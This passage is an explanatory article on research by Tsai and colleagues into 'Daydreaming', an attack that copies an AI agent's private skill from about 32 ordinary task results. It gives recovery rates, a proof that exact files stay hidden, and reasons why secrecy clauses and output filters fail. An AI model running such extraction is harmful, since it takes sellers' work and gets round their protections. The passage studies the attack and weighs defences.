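Across seven skills and three models, Daydreaming recovered between 35.8% and 86.8% of the skills' benefit from results alone. It needed about 32 tasks per skill. In the example above, the copy would score about 54 at the low end of that range and 75 at the high end, compared with 80 for the original. The range comes from the paper's introduction and is a better summary than the abstract, which gives only the top figure and mentions four models.

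The researchers also tested attackers with more access. Those who could see which tools the agent had used and what the tools returned recovered 87.0%. Those who could run the same agent without its skill and compare the results recovered 86.0%. Both figures are almost the same as the best result from outputs alone, so hiding the agent's tool use would apparently not have protected the seller.

Seven skills are a small sample, and these were evidently test services, since the researchers could measure each agent with and without its skill. A commercial service may depend on a large private database that nobody could rebuild from 32 results. The copies also varied widely in quality, with some recovering as little as 35.8% of the original skill's benefit.

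#### Why the wording can stay hidden

A copy can work well without containing any of the seller's sentences. Tsai and colleagues also prove that no attacker of this kind can be sure of recovering the exact files. Imagine two versions of a skill, A and B, that differ only in a note the agent never opens. Both produce the same results with the same probabilities, so the results can't help the attacker tell them apart. If an attacker guesses A with probability q and B otherwise, and the two versions are equally likely, the chance of being right is

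½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

More tasks don't improve it. The same holds for an attacker who can see the agent's tools or run the agent without its skill.

The text of the copy is the attacker's own, which hardly matters to a competitor. A rival security firm wants a skill that picks out the right alerts and has no use for the original's notes or phrasing. But the difference matters a good deal to someone studying what operators write. The copy would be misleading in a prompt collection unless it was labeled as the attacker's text, and it could omit a rule that a user would object to, such as Cellar Guide's preference for the house label.

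#### Why a rule against disclosure doesn't help

A secrecy clause or an output filter can't stop Daydreaming, because the customer asks for ordinary work and receives ordinary results. Tsai and colleagues assumed these defences were active throughout.

To block the attack, a seller would have to refuse genuine tasks or return worse results, which would also hurt honest customers. Monitoring for unusual use might catch some attackers, but 32 tasks could easily look like a normal customer's first week. A contract may be more useful because it can forbid customers to build a rival from the results, however they word their requests. The seller would still have to notice the copy and prove where it came from. OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Veracity Health over an alleged imitation was settled without a ruling.
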